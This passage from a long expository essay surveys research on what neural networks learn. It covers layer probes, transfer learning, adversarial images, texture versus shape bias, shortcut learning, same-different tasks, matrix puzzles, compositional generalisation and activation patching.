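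On read newspaper text, their network got 27.3 percent of words wrong with no other knowledge of English. A list of permitted words cut this to 21.9 percent, and statistics on three-word sequences cut it to 8.2 percent. Much of the apparent skill at recognizing sounds therefore comes from knowledge of which words are likely. In 2020, the system wav2vec 2.0 learned from the raw sound waves of 53,000 hours of untranscribed speech. After training on only ten minutes of transcribed speech, it got 4.8 percent of words wrong on clear recordings, again with help from a language model.

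### Evidence that the layers recode the input

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) examined the stages between a network's input and its answers, which a low error rate doesn't show. They fitted a separate linear classifier, called a probe, to the output of each of the 16 main blocks of ResNet-50, a trained convolutional network. A probe is a weighted sum for each category, so it succeeds only if the layers before it have made the categories easy to separate. The probes' error rate was 99 percent at the input, 94 percent after the first block and 31 percent after the last, and it rose only once along the way, by one percentage point.

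Like the hidden units for XOR, the layers add no information but make the relevant information easier to use. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as a page of digits. The digits hold at least as much information, but a person could not recognize the lion from them in time to run away.

Two details weaken the result a little. First, the probes received the average of each feature map over the whole picture, which at the input would leave only the average red, green and blue. Later blocks have more maps, so their probes receive more numbers. But the error still fell from 77 to 51 percent across six successive blocks with 1,024 maps each. Second, in a small digit network, random layers cut the probes' error from 8 to 2 percent before any training, so some of the benefit of recoding comes without learning.

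Features that a network learns for one set of image categories can also be useful for other tasks. In *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014) took 4,096 numbers from a late layer of a network trained on ImageNet and gave them to a linear classifier for other tasks. With some cropped and rotated training images added, the classifier identified 69.0 percent of indoor scenes, such as bakeries and bowling alleys, compared with 64.0 percent for a hand-built system that took weeks to tune. Without the extra images, it identified 58.4 percent. On flowers it scored 86.8 percent, compared with 80.7 percent for the best earlier system, although the earlier system also received the outline of each flower.

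In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues found that first layers learn much the same edge and colour detectors whatever the training images, while later layers become specialised. Features transferred less well the further the new task was from the original one, but even features from distant tasks could work better than random ones.

A network can learn useful features without category labels. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 7 billion weights on unlabelled images. Methods of this kind train a network to give similar codes to differently cropped and recoloured copies of one photograph. Systems built on the network, with its weights fixed after training, achieved record results in locating and outlining objects. Although the images had no labels, the people who chose the alterations still taught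 the network that a change of framing or colour shouldn't matter much.

In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues compared networks trained to categorise objects with recorded responses of cells in the visual cortex of macaque monkeys. Weighted sums of the top layer's outputs predicted about half of the explainable variation in inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, and a middle layer better predicted responses at an earlier stage. The networks were trained without brain data, so the match suggests that the task itself favours certain recodings. It doesn't show that the brain learns or computes them in the same way, because a weighted sum of thousands of units can fit a cell's responses even if no single unit behaves like that cell. Drew Linsley and colleagues reported in 2023 that recent networks, though more accurate on ImageNet, predicted responses in inferior temporal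 cortex less well than some older ones.

### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the small change to an image that would most increase a network's error. They found changes that people could hardly see but that made the network misclassify the image. Images altered this way are now called adversarial examples. The same change often caused errors in a second network trained on different images, so the problem wasn't specific to one set of weights.

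This attack exploits the same weak cues that make recognition possible. Suppose a unit adds up 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If every pixel changes by 0.01 in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel and the total typically moves by about 0.01. If every change matches the sign of its weight, the total moves by 1, a hundred times as far. Adding up weak cues therefore protects against independent errors but not coordinated ones. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that simple linear classifiers are vulnerable too, so the weakness isn't unique to deep networks.

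The main defence is to attack the training images and train the network to classify them correctly anyway. This has helped, but slowly. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten categories that the best networks classify almost perfectly when the images are unaltered. When no pixel could change by more than about 3 percent of the brightness range, the paper's best network scored 74 percent, then a record. The paper predicted that accuracy would level off near 90 percent with larger networks and more data, after roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. People also scored about 90 percent in a small test, because some of the attacked images no longer look like their original category,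 so the network trailed human performance by about 16 points.

Training on more ordinary images doesn't make networks immune to adversarial attacks either. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares 36 networks trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The gains in robustness leveled off as the data grew, and careful selection of images mattered more than their number.

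Even a network that resists these attacks may categorize images differently from people. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested four robust networks. The best scored 79.7 percent on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 62.3 percent under attack. The researchers used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the networks confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each network agreed with people about half the time.

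That figure is weaker evidence against the networks than it seems. Exactly one of the two networks agrees with any given choice, so the average had to be 50 percent. It shows that none of the four was much closer to people than the others. A fairer comparison used 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3 percent of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3 percent of the time. Robust training seems to bring networks closer to biological vision in some respects. Reznik and colleagues cite recent work in which images designed using robust networks controlled the responses of monkey cortex better than images designed using ordinary ones.

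### Texture and shape

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, found that ResNet-50 relied more on texture than on shape to classify pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. When the answer matched one of the two objects, people chose the shape 95.9 percent of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1 percent. The usual account of these networks, in which edges combine into parts and parts into objects, implies that they recognise things by shape.

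A network can do well on ImageNet without learning shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that sees only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and cannot tell how they are arranged. It still had the right category among its five best guesses for 70.0 percent of ImageNet photographs. They then repainted the photographs in the styles of random artworks, which made surface texture useless as a cue. A network of the same design trained on the repainted images reached only 10.0 percent. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on those images reached 79.0 percent, and its preference for shape rose from 22 to 81 percent. The ResNet-50 design could therefore use shape, but it didn't need to do so to succeed on the original photographs. Much of the ImageNet task seems to require only adding up local evidence, without relating the parts of an object to one another.

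Later work has cast doubt on the test. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, objected that it put the misleading texture all over the background as well as on the object. They removed one kind of information at a time instead:

- With texture smoothed away, a ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80 percent of its accuracy.
- With the picture cut into nine squares and shuffled, it kept 83 percent.
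- With the picture cut into 36 squares and shuffled, it kept only 28 percent, whereas people kept 76 percent.

So the network depended mainly on the shapes of small parts and much less on their overall arrangement. Modern training raised the last figure from 28 to 62 percent in the same design, and a newer convolutional network reached 65 percent.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, note that the score doesn't reflect overall accuracy, so a network that recognises 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80 and 20 percent. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing texture from the background raised the score of ordinary networks about as much as retraining on repainted images did. A rise from 22 to 81 percent therefore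 can't be attributed entirely to better use of shape. With clearer images, Kim and colleagues found almost no preference for either shape or texture in ResNet-50, and a preference for shape in large networks trained on far more data.

Larger models have not consistently come closer to the human preference for shape. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) reported a closer match to that preference than any earlier model had achieved. But among the multimodal models tested in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), the largest did not rely on shape the most, and GPT-4V was among those that relied on it least.

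The order of training matters too. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) began with blurred, faint and nearly colourless pictures, then increased their sharpness, contrast and colour on a schedule modelled on human eyesight from birth to age 25. Training this way on 1.5 million images raised the shape score from 0.34 to 0.70 and slightly improved accuracy. A stronger version reached 0.90, within the human range. Presenting the same degrees of blur, contrast and colour in random order worked less well. These results complicate an earlier finding by Geirhos and others, summarised by Machine Learning for Science (2022), that large datasets narrowed the gap with human vision much more than biologically motivated training did.

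### Shortcut learning

Reliance on local detail is one case of shortcut learning, in which a network learns a rule that works on its training data and on similar test data but isn't the rule people intended. A real counterpart to the red-collared cats of the original argument comes from 2018, when John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from two hospital systems. About a third of the patients from one had pneumonia, compared with about one in a hundred from the other. A network could identify the hospital system from the X-rays almost perfectly, so the detector could do well by recognizing the hospital system instead of signs of pneumonia. It did noticeably worse on X-rays from a third hospital.

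Ordinary photographs contain similar clues, because cows tend to stand in fields and ovens in kitchens. MIT's *Image recognition accuracy* describes ObjectNet, a test set designed to break the links between objects and their usual backgrounds. When ObjectNet appeared in 2019, leading networks scored 40 to 45 points lower on it than on ImageNet. By 2022, a Google model trained on billions of captioned images scored 82.5 percent on ObjectNet and 85.2 on ImageNet. More varied data had closed most of the gap, presumably because a clue that holds in one collection often fails in another.

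A harder test uses pictures in which the parts of a scene form a large hidden shape, such as village houses that together form a cat. Lu and colleagues report that a standard ResNet-50 named the hidden shape in 8.7 percent of such pictures, GPT-4o in 15.2 percent and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 21.2 percent. Their own network reached 36.2 percent with a tiny fraction of the data. Both commercial models are too old to indicate what the best systems of late 2026 can do. Most of the networks named the scene instead, which was the better guide in nearly every photograph they were trained on.

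Some of the human advantage may come from taking more time. *A Comparison Between Humans and AI at Recognizing Objects in Unusual Poses* found that most leading networks did badly when an object was upside down or at an odd angle, though Gemini 1.5 did very well. People also did well, but they dropped to the level of the networks when they saw the pictures only briefly.

### Raw input, data or built-in assumptions

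The 2012 network combined raw pixels, a million labelled examples and convolution, so we can't tell from its victory which of them mattered. If someone scrambled the pixels of every photograph in the same fixed way, the input would be as raw and complete as before. A network with every unit connected to every pixel would, on average, learn just as well from the scrambled pictures, because nothing in its design depends on which pixels are neighbours. A convolutional network would lose most of its advantage, so raw input alone doesn't explain the success of convolution.

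The vision transformer separates the effect of data from that of built-in assumptions more directly. In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2020) cut each picture into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and gave them to a transformer as if they were words. The network can combine information from any of the squares from the first layer, and it has to learn which ones are neighbours. A few assumptions remain, since the pixels in a square stay together and the same weights encode every square. These networks scored a few points below convolutional networks of similar size when trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, but did better than them when trained on 300 million.

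A very large dataset can therefore replace most of the built-in assumptions. Siméoni and colleagues write that matching the original vision transformer without that collection takes "substantial effort". Hugo Touvron and colleagues managed it in 2020 with ImageNet alone. They trained on heavily altered copies of the images, and got their best results by also having the transformer imitate a convolutional network's answers. In effect, they put some of the missing assumptions back through the training data. Designs that restore an emphasis on neighbouring squares remain useful, and Kim and colleagues found that two of them responded to shape more strongly than the plain transformer did.

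Raw input seems to matter mainly because it keeps details that a designer might have thrown away, but it doesn't have to be completely raw. Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of recordings in 2022, receives a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch, with the pitches spaced roughly as people hear them. A fixed formula computes this chart from the sound wave. Engineers designed that conversion decades ago, and it evidently preserves the details needed to recognise speech.

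This makes the traditional comparison between perception and abstraction rather unfair. The networks that succeeded at perception had either an architecture designed for pictures or hundreds of millions of examples. Marcus's networks, which failed to copy a final digit, had ten inputs, no shared weights and at most 512 different training strings.

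## Controlled tests of relations and rules

A fairer test of abstraction would use networks designed for pictures and give them plenty of examples. The pictures should be simple, so that extracting features is easy, and the right answer should depend on how the shapes in a picture are related.

### Same or different

Fleuret, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing machines and humans on a visual categorization test*, devised 23 problems of this kind. Each has two categories of picture, made of random closed curves in black on white, and a rule that separates them. In one problem the two shapes in a picture are either identical or different. In another, a small shape is either inside a large one or outside it. Twenty people saw pictures one at a time, chose a category and learned whether they were right. They worked out the rule in 397 of 460 attempts, after about six pictures on average.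 The better of two standard learning programs, neither of them a neural network, got its error rate below 10 percent on only 11 problems after training on 10,000 pictures. (The people did have some help, since earlier pictures stayed on the screen, already sorted.)

On several problems, the program's error rate fell from over 30 percent to under 5 percent when it received richer measurements of the pictures, including Fourier coefficients, the strengths of the waves that add up to a picture. These can reveal identical shapes. If a picture contains a shape and a copy some distance to its right, any horizontal wave for which that distance is half a wavelength, one and a half, two and a half, and so on cancels out, because the copy's contribution is exactly opposite to the original's. These gaps appear whatever the shape is, while two different shapes generally don't produce them. Sameness is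 then a surface cue, so much of the program's difficulty lay in how the pictures were encoded.

Kim, Ricci and Serre (2018), in *Not-So-CLEVR*, trained nine convolutional networks on each of the 23 problems, with a million pictures per problem. Matthew Ricci told Quanta Magazine (2021) that they studied sameness because it is about the simplest thing one can ask about a picture that doesn't depend on its features. The networks did uniformly worse on problems about sameness than on problems about position, such as whether two shapes touch. In the hardest problem for the networks, one shape is a mirror image of the other, and even the best network was still close to guessing after a million examples. A companion paper, *Same-different problems strain convolutional neural networks* (Ricci, Kim and Serre, 2018), reports that people learn this problem from about six.

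The pictures for different problems also look different, which might explain the gap. Kim and colleagues therefore made one set of pictures for both kinds of question. Each picture contained two small square patterns of pixels. One network was trained to classify the squares as side by side or one above the other, and another of the same design was trained to classify them as identical or different. The networks learned the position question easily in every run. On the sameness question, more than half the runs never did better than chance when the pictures were more than 60 pixels wide, even with 20 million training pictures.

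Enlarging the patterns from 3 by 3 pixels to 7 by 7 raised the number of possible patterns from 512 to about 560 trillion but made learning no harder, so the networks weren't memorising patterns. Enlarging the picture did make learning harder. Kim and colleagues suggest that the networks learned to subtract one region of the picture from another, with a separate template for each arrangement of the two regions. Two 4-by-4 patterns can have about 6,300 relative positions in a picture 60 pixels wide, and about 62,000 in one 180 pixels wide. In the position question, moving a square by one pixel rarely changes the answer, whereas in the same-different question, changing one pixel inside a square turns "same" into "different", which is the same difficulty as in XOR.

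The problem disappeared when Kim and colleagues put each square in its own picture and passed the two pictures through separate copies of the network. They concluded that a network needs something like attention or working memory to isolate objects, much as Minsky had argued. *Differential Involvement of EEG Oscillatory Components in Sameness versus Spatial-Relation Visual Reasoning* confirmed the gap between the two kinds of question and found that electrical activity in people's brains differed depending on which kind they were answering. This difference may well reflect attention and working memory.

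Networks, however, can learn the task without either. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, successfully trained ResNet-50 on the sameness problems. ResNet-50 has 50 layers and no feedback, while the networks tested on the 23 problems in 2018 had at most six convolutional layers. *A brain-inspired object-based attention network for multiobject recognition and visual reasoning* reports that deep networks of this family exceed 99 percent accuracy on the identical-shapes problem, while the shallower AlexNet performs at chance. The failures of 2018 therefore came at least partly from architecture, specifically from too little depth rather than a missing faculty.

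### Transfer to new kinds of picture

Those successes used test pictures from the same generator as the training pictures. Puebla and Bowers (2022), in *Can deep convolutional neural networks support relational reasoning in the same-different task?*, argued that a network that has learned sameness should recognise it in any kind of picture. They trained ResNet networks on pairs of random outlines, then tested them on nine other kinds of pair. They measured the probability that a network would rate a random "same" picture higher than a random "different" one, so guessing scores 0.5. The networks scored above 0.9 on new pictures of the original kind and did well on similar-looking polygons, but ResNet-50 scored 0.7 or less on coloured outlines, filled shapes, arrows and angular S-shaped lines.

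Puebla and Bowers then trained networks on all ten kinds of picture, and also trained them to judge which object was further to the right. The networks judged position almost perfectly on four new kinds of picture. They judged sameness passably with rectangles and poorly with the rest, so they could locate the objects but not compare them reliably.

Most of the errors were cases of calling different objects the same, which the training pictures may partly explain. Two of the random outlines used in training differ almost everywhere, whereas a "different" pair in the new pictures might be two straight lines of slightly unequal length, or two figures in which a large and a small circle have swapped places. A network that had learned "roughly alike" instead of "identical" would do well on the outlines but make mistakes on these pairs. However, some of the ten training sets also contained pairs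 with small differences, and these only partly corrected the problem.

Giving each object its own picture, as Kim and colleagues had done, raised performance on one new kind, pairs of connected squares, from poor to excellent, but networks trained on polygons alone still failed on the S-shaped lines. Puebla and Bowers concluded that some sort of symbolic machinery might be necessary. In an article republished by Nautilus, Puebla called it "very unlikely" that convolutional networks would solve the problem by themselves. Funke advised against making such claims about convolutional networks in general.

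### Pretraining and meta-learning

Results from 2023 onwards support Funke's caution. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues began with networks already trained on other images. The best was a vision transformer pretrained with CLIP, a method that teaches a network to match pictures with their captions. They trained it further on 6,400 pictures of one kind and tested it on unfamiliar objects of all four kinds. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score 50.

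| Trained on | Squiggles | Handwritten characters | Coloured, textured shapes | Photographed objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
| Handwritten characters | 55.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 |
| Coloured, textured shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Photographed objects | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

The network and its pretraining are the same in every row, so the low scores come from the training pictures. A network trained on coloured shapes or photographs can compare colours or textures and ignore shape, but this doesn't work on squiggles, which differ only in shape. Training on squiggles forces the network to compare shapes, so it produced the most general rule, even though squiggles look least like the photographs used in pretraining.

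Pretraining mattered just as much. When they started from random weights, the same transformer and ResNet-50 both did no better than chance on squiggles, so depth alone isn't enough with this little data. Before any further training, a linear classifier could judge sameness from the CLIP transformer's codes with 80 to 100 percent accuracy, depending on the kind of picture, so most of the recoding had come from training on captioned photographs. However, one of the five training runs on squiggles transferred much less well than the others. "Same" here also meant identical pixel for pixel. The best networks did reach up to 90 percent on realistic images of three-dimensional objects, with no further training.

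Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, went back to the small networks of 2018 and used no pretraining at all. They changed only the training method. Ordinary training looks for one set of weights φ that minimises the total error over all tasks, Σₜ Lₜ(φ). Meta-learning, in the version they used, looks for starting weights θ that minimise

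Σₜ Lₜ(θ − α∇Lₜ(θ)),

which is the error left after a small training step on each task. Here a task was sameness for one kind of shape, such as polygons or arrows. The network practised on four to ten labelled pictures of one kind, then had to judge three more. What it carried from one task to the next had to be useful for shapes of every kind.

Both methods used the same pictures. After ordinary training, networks of all three depths mostly scored near chance, even on familiar kinds of shape. After meta-learning, the six-layer network was almost perfect on familiar kinds, and it scored about 95 percent or more on seven of the ten kinds when Gupta and colleagues left that kind out of training. It did worse on arrows, scrambled shapes and S-shaped lines, but still beat the much larger ResNets, which had also done poorly on those three. The comparison isn't quite even, because the meta-trained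 network also gets a few labelled practice pictures with each test task, and an ordinarily trained network doesn't. Even so, Puebla's prediction doesn't hold for most of these shapes. The architecture could represent the relation and the pictures contained enough information to learn it, but the networks didn't learn it through ordinary training.

### The relational bottleneck

Another approach builds the comparison into the network. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (Webb, Frankland and colleagues, 2023) uses the term "relational bottleneck" for a design in which later layers receive only the results of comparing items, not the items themselves. The simplest comparison is the dot product, which multiplies two lists of numbers position by position and adds up the products.

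Suppose a network has to recognise the pattern ABA, with A coded as (1, 0) and B as (0, 1). The dot product of A with itself is 1 and that of A with B is 0, so the full set of comparisons is:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Two new items might be coded as (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). Each has a dot product of 1 with itself, and the two have a dot product of 0 with each other. In the order ABA, they produce the same table as the old ones. What the later layers have learned about this pattern therefore applies to the new items without further training, since the input to those layers is the same.

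*Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) recounts that networks built this way can apply a rule to new items almost perfectly. An early one from 2021 used a separate memory to connect items with their roles, and a simpler one from 2022 passed on little more than a table like the one above. *A Relational Inductive Bias for Dimensional Abstraction in Neural Networks* (2024) adds that the restriction can also improve the codes. A network given only comparisons learned to represent separate features of its input separately, and did so from relatively little data.

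These results show that architecture can supply the missing bias, but the designer has solved part of the problem. Puebla and Bowers note that the 2021 network received images of individual objects, so it didn't have to find them in a scene. A plain dot product gives the same result whichever item comes first, so it can't express "larger than". A network can get round this by recoding the two items with different weights before it compares them. Some tasks, such as naming the odd one out, require the item's identity as well as its relations, so practical designs usually add relational layers to ordinary ones.

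The gain is much smaller when the material isn't purely relational. One such combined design learns relational puzzles from far less data than an ordinary transformer. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* reports that on web text the design lowered perplexity from 16.94 to 16.09 in a model with 350 million weights, and by less in larger models. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. Perhaps an ordinary transformer already learns many of the comparisons that text requires, since it uses dot products to decide which words to combine.

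### Matrix puzzles

Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test from the 1930s, shows a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing. The test-taker has to infer the rules the pictures follow and choose the missing picture from eight candidates. For example, shapes may grow from left to right, or the third picture in each row may contain only the lines that appear in exactly one of the first two, another case of XOR.

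In 2018 David Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind generated more than a million puzzles like these for each of several tests. Every rule combined a relation, a type of object and an attribute, such as "progression, shape, size", so the researchers could leave chosen combinations out of training. Their best network, which compared pictures in pairs, was right 63 percent of the time when the test puzzles were of the same kind as the training puzzles. When the shades or sizes lay beyond the range used in training, it was right only 17 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing.

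Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2025), in *Advancing Generalization Across a Variety of Abstract Visual Reasoning Tasks*, give results on the same tests for newer networks, including their own, PoNG. Two others are DRNet, which combines the outputs of two image encoders, and Slot-Abstractor, which separates each picture into objects and then applies a relational bottleneck.

| What is new in the test puzzles | DRNet | PoNG | Slot-Abstractor |
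|---|---|---|---|
| Only the particular puzzles | 99.1 | 98.1 | 91.5 |
| Values between familiar ones | 83.8 | 75.2 | 91.6 |
| Pairings of familiar rules | 78.1 | 97.7 | 78.3 |
| Some of the rules themselves | 48.8 | 46.1 | 20.4 |
| Any rule about the colour of shapes | 13.1 | 12.6 | 14.3 |
| Values beyond the familiar range | 22.2 | 19.9 | 39.3 |

Seven years of work almost eliminated errors on familiar kinds of puzzle, but progress was much slower on puzzles with values outside the training range. Slot-Abstractor did best on these unfamiliar values, as expected of a network that passes comparisons forward. It did worst of the three when some of the rules were new, so the bottleneck doesn't help with every kind of generalization.

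The trouble with unfamiliar values seems to come from how inputs are coded. One possible remedy is to rescale each feature within a puzzle by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Sizes of 1, 2 and 3 then become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do sizes of 7, 8 and 9. PoNG includes a step of this kind, and removing it lowered its scores by 5 to 7 points in tests that applied new rules to colour or size. Even with this step, PoNG scored only 19.9 percent on values outside the familiar range. The rescaling comes after the layers that turn pixels into features, and those layers may already have distorted shades or sizes that were absent from training.

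Networks can score much lower when puzzles combine rules and attributes in new ways. In one set of tests, an attribute such as colour stays constant within each row of every training puzzle, then follows some other rule in the test puzzles. PoNG scored 95.9 percent on puzzles like those in training, 59 to 80 percent when one attribute followed a rule it had not followed in training, and 32 to 45 percent when two did. The training data are at least partly responsible, because "colour never changes along a row" fits every example. A network can avoid that conclusion if its design favours treating all attributes alike. The Scattering Compositional Learner, for example, divides the numbers that represent a picture into groups and processes every group with the same weights. *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning* (Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky, 2025) compared it with three other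 networks on simplified matrices, and the Scattering Compositional Learner generalised best and came closest to human behaviour.

However, comparisons between architectures are less reliable than such tables suggest. When Małkiński and Mańdziuk trained 13 earlier networks in one standard way, one network's accuracy fell from the 98.5 percent its developers had reported to 70.4 percent, and another's fell from 95.7 to 51.0 percent. PoNG's success depended on extra labels identifying the rules that each training puzzle followed. Without them, its accuracy on one set of puzzles fell from 89.3 to 32.7 percent. Information about the intermediate steps made a hard task learnable, as in the theorems about parity.

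Some high scores didn't reflect reasoning. In RAVEN, a popular collection of puzzles, each wrong answer differs from the right one in a single attribute. If the right answer is a large black pentagon, the others might include a small black pentagon, a large grey pentagon and a large black square. Most of the candidates are large, most are black and most are pentagons, so picking the most common value of each attribute gives the right answer without looking at the grid. Sheng Hu and colleagues trained a network on the candidates alone, and it scored about 90 percent. They then built a version without this flaw, which Małkiński and Mańdziuk used.

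A model may also answer wrongly because it misjudges a size or a shade. *I-RAVEN-X* (2025) avoids this by giving language models the puzzles as lists of attribute values. It attaches probabilities to the values to simulate uncertain perception, and the experimenter controls the amount of uncertainty.

### Analogies and the choice of wrong answers

An analogy requires applying a relation from one set of items to another. A simple case is matching pairs by whether the two items in each pair are the same, as Geiger and colleagues' networks learned to do. People and chimpanzees have succeeded at this, but pigeons and some other primates have not, according to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025).

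Hill, Santoro and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Make Analogies by Contrasting Abstract Relational Structure*, tested networks on a harder kind of puzzle. The top row of each puzzle showed a relation in one domain, such as an increasing number of shapes. The bottom row showed the first two pictures of a sequence in another domain, such as the colour of lines. The network had to choose, from four candidates, the picture that completed the bottom row with the same relation.

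In normal training, the wrong candidates had values chosen at random from the right domain. In contrastive training, each wrong candidate completed the bottom row correctly according to some other relation, so a network needed the top row to tell which relation applied. Hill and colleagues checked this by hiding the top row. A network could then reach only 32 percent with contrasting wrong answers, when guessing would give 25 percent. With random wrong answers it could still reach 97 percent, so normal training had been rewarding networks for picking answers without using the top row.

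They also trained four kinds of network both ways and tested each on pairs of domains it hadn't had to connect before. Half the test questions had random wrong answers and half had contrasting ones.

| Network | Normal training | Contrastive training |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, then recurrent | 79 | 90 |
| ResNet-50 | 77 | 82 |
| Parallel ResNet-50 | 75 | 89 |
| Relation network | 72 | 95 |

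Contrastive training improved every network, by 13 points on average, which was more than the 7-point gap between the best and worst architectures under normal training. Under contrastive training that gap grew to 13 points. The relation network went from last place to first, so its design, which was intended for relations, was an advantage only when the training questions required relations.

The main failure here was in the training data, but contrast didn't fix everything. On contrasting questions with values beyond the training range, contrast raised accuracy from 43 to 62 percent. Six years later, the best result Małkiński and Mańdziuk listed for that test was 74 percent, while their own network reached 98 percent on new pairs of domains.

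### Solving puzzles without prior training

Barak and Loewenstein (2024), in *Untrained neural networks can demonstrate memorization-independent abstract reasoning*, tested a network with random weights that had no training on other puzzles. They showed it five pictures in which one feature (the colour, number or size of some shapes) rose steadily, and it had to pick the sixth picture from four candidates. Other features could vary at random as distractors.

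The network turns each picture into a single number z. It then adjusts its weights in ten small steps to reduce the average of

(zᵢ − zᵢ₊₁ + θ)²

over neighbouring pictures, where θ is also adjustable. This expression is zero if z rises by θ each time. If the five pictures gave 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, with θ at 2, a candidate that gave 12 would score 0 and one that gave 7 would score 25. The network picks the candidate with the lowest score, and it starts afresh with new random weights for the next puzzle.

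The network was right 58 percent of the time on average, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and was nearly perfect on some tasks without distractors. Accuracy barely fell when the convolutional layers kept their random weights, but it fell to 34 percent when the later layers kept theirs instead. Random convolutional layers produce many different measurements of a picture. Some of these happen to rise along the sequence, and the ten training steps strengthen them.

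This rules out memorised puzzles as the explanation, a common suspicion about trained networks, but it is weaker evidence of abstract reasoning. The formula already assumes that something changes by equal amounts, so the network only has to find what changes. Adding shapes, enlarging them or darkening them all change a picture's total darkness, so a fairly crude measurement may pick up the right feature. Accuracy dropped when distractors also affected the measurements.

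### Combining words by rule

In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested the systematicity that Fodor and Pylyshyn had demanded. They used SCAN, an artificial language of about 21,000 commands, which a recurrent network had to translate into actions. "Jump" means JUMP, "walk twice" means WALK WALK, and "run left" means LTURN RUN. When the training set was a random 80 percent of the commands, the network got nearly all the others right.

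They then trained the network on "jump" only by itself, but on every sort of command for the other verbs. Anyone who understands "walk twice" and "jump" should understand "jump twice", but the network got only about 1 percent of the new "jump" commands right. In the same test with "turn left", it got about 90 percent right, because the action LTURN also occurs in commands such as "run left". The network therefore had practice combining LTURN with other actions, while it had only seen JUMP alone. The input code also contributed, because each word started out unrelated to the others, as in Marcus's identity task, so nothing marked "jump" as the same sort of word as "walk".

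Lake and Baroni's 2023 *Nature* article, *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, described a remedy. They trained an ordinary transformer on 100,000 small tasks, each with its own randomly generated grammar. In one task, "dax" might mean a red circle, "wif" a green circle and "fep" "repeat three times", so "dax fep" meant three red circles. The same words had other meanings in the next task. For each task, the network received a few worked examples and had to interpret new phrases such as "wif fep". Memorised meanings were no use in a new task, so the network had to learn to work out meanings from the examples and combine them.

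People answered about 81 percent of the questions correctly on a grammar that was new to them. A version of the network whose training included some typically human mistakes scored about 82 percent. After similar training on SCAN, with word meanings that changed from task to task, the network got fewer than 1 percent of the commands wrong on the "jump" test. The transformer had no built-in symbols or rules of grammar, so the failure of 2018 didn't show that a network needs them to combine a new word with familiar ones. But it got every command wrong in a test that required longer sequences of actions than any in its training. Varying the meanings of words had taught it to use words in new places, but hadn't given it practice at producing longer sequences than it had seen.

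## What is found inside trained networks

Researchers can't tell from a test score whether a network has learned a rule or a large collection of special cases. Lake and Baroni's transformer combined new words with familiar ones almost perfectly but failed to generalize to longer commands, getting every one wrong. To find out what a network computes, researchers have to examine its internal states, which they can record and alter freely.

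### Reading a state and changing it

One method is to fit a probe, as Alain and Bengio did with image recognisers. A successful probe shows that a layer holds a piece of information, but the network may not use it.

To test for use, researchers run the network on one input, replace part of its internal state with the same part from a run on another input, and check whether the answer changes as predicted. They call this an interchange intervention, or activation patching. Suppose a network receives two pairs of items and has to say whether the pairs agree, meaning that both contain identical items or both contain different ones. A program for this task could judge each pair separately and then compare the two verdicts. If the network works the same way, some part of its state should hold the verdict on pair 1, and moving that part from one run to another should have this effect:

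| Run | Items | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Do the pairs agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | AA, BC | same | different | no |
| Donor | DE, FF | different | same | no |
| Original with the donor's verdict on pair 1 | AA, BC | different | different | yes |

Both ordinary runs give "no", so a "yes" can't come from copying the donor's answer.

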